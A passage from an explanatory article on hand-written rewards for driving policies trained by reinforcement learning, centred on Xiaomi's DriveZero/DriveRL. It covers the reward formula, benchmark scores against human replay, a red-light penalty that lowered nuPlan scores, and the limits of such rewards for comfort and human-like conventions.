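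Even so, policies trained on hand-written rewards have become very good at simulated driving. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a simple reward beat more complex ones by a large margin in CARLA, a driving simulator. It also reports a score of 90.6 out of 100 on Val14, a standard set of scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, with reacting traffic. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a policy by self-play, without demonstrations, and scored above 93.8 on the same test. This supersedes the poor result for self-play in Tomov and colleagues' comparison.

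### What DriveZero's reward asks for

The carmaker Xiaomi went further in September 2026. *DriveZero* (Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy, DriveRL, that learned entirely by trial and error, and a camera-only planner that learned from DriveRL's trajectories. Human recordings supplied the starting scenes and destinations, but no examples of how to drive. Training took about 21 hours on 96 processors and simulated up to 330 years of driving.

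Each training run lasts at most 110 steps, or 22 seconds. A collision ends the run and costs 1 point. Leaving the road also ends it and costs about 2 points, depending on speed. Reaching the goal earns 0.5. At every other step, the policy earns

(1/110) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆,

where each q lies between 0 and 1. The six scores cover crossing lanes, keeping to the centreline, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because they multiply, excellent comfort can't make up for a dangerously short time to collision, as it can in a linear cost.

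Knox and colleagues' checks give mixed results for this reward. Without discounting, a perfect run earns 1.5 points, a car that stays stopped in its lane can earn up to 1, and a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway earns −0.5. These outcomes are in the right order, but on these figures a policy that crashes on one run in four, or once every 770 metres at 10 m/s, scores the same as one that never moves.

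DriveRL drives far better than the indifference point suggests. On Val14, its collision score was about 98.6 out of 100 or higher, whether or not the other cars reacted. A low collision penalty does harm only when the policy has to choose between risking a crash and giving up something else, and in most scenes a well-trained policy can reach the goal safely. The indifference point therefore indicates what could go wrong in rare, difficult scenes, but it predicts average behaviour poorly.

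The nuPlan score combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with some traffic rules over 15 seconds. The table compares DriveRL with a replay of what the human driver did.

| Test set | Others replayed: DriveRL / human | Others react: DriveRL / human |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 95.2 / 93.5 | 94.3 / 80.3 |
| Test14-hard | 90.0 / 86.0 | 89.2 / 68.8 |
| Test14-random | 94.5 / 94.0 | 95.0 / 75.9 |

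DriveRL scores higher in all six comparisons, but the right-hand column is unfair to the human. In that column the other cars react, so they no longer do what they did in the recording, and the replayed human can't respond. When the other cars are replayed too, DriveRL's average lead is about 2 points instead of 18. The lead is real on this score, and the reward covers much the same things as the score.

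Neither the nuPlan score nor DriveRL's reward includes a penalty for running red lights. In a separate experiment with less computing power, the Xiaomi team added one to the reward. In scenes where the human had obeyed the light, the violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. A team that tuned its reward to the benchmark would have removed the penalty, and its car would have run more red lights.

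Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road, but *DriveZero* gives no distances or takeover rates. DriveRL's performance on the road therefore can't be compared with TreeIRL's.

Writing the reward by hand avoids several problems that no amount of data can solve. The team knows what the policy is optimising, can change one penalty without refitting the rest, and doesn't have to guess how human mistakes relate to human preferences. Going by the 2026 results, this is the stronger approach for basic safety and progress along a route. But the reward's designers can still forget to include something.

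### Where human driving is still needed

Engineers cannot write down a correct answer for some parts of driving, including comfort. DriveRL's comfort scores on nuPlan were between 96 and 99. On NAVSIMv2, a different benchmark, it scored 18.2 and 10.9 in the two stages of a test of whether successive plans change abruptly, the lowest of the 12 systems compared. A system trained on human paths scored 79.1 and 76.0. A reward can evidently satisfy one definition of comfort and fail another. An inferred cost has helped with comfort in TreeIRL, where adding a scorer to tree search made reports of jerky driving much rarer.

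Personal style is a natural use for the same reason. Two passengers may prefer different safe following distances, and a few minutes of each person's driving could show which distance they prefer. The evidence is still thin. Overlapping data probably inflated the advantage that Huang and colleagues found for personal costs, and nobody in their study rode in a car that used them. If a safety filter or a hand-written penalty handles the dangerous cases, errors in a personal cost would mostly just annoy the passenger.

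A cost used to predict other drivers should describe what they actually do, not what they ought to do. If most people follow too closely in fog, a planner should predict this but not copy it. Much of what would be an error in a cost that guides the car is therefore useful for predicting traffic. A network trained directly on recorded paths can also make such predictions. A cost is more useful for predicting how drivers would respond to a manoeuvre that is rare in the recordings, although a wrong model of the driver can make that prediction wrong too.

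Self-play could eventually take over some of this work. The Xiaomi team used it for the version of DriveRL that runs on real cars because replayed and rule-based traffic doesn't respond as people do. But cars that learn only from each other may settle on conventions that human drivers don't share. *DriveZero* cites a 2026 study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, in which a small amount of human driving data moved self-play towards human conventions. The nuPlan benchmark can't show how much this matters, because its reactive traffic uses a formula for following the car ahead.
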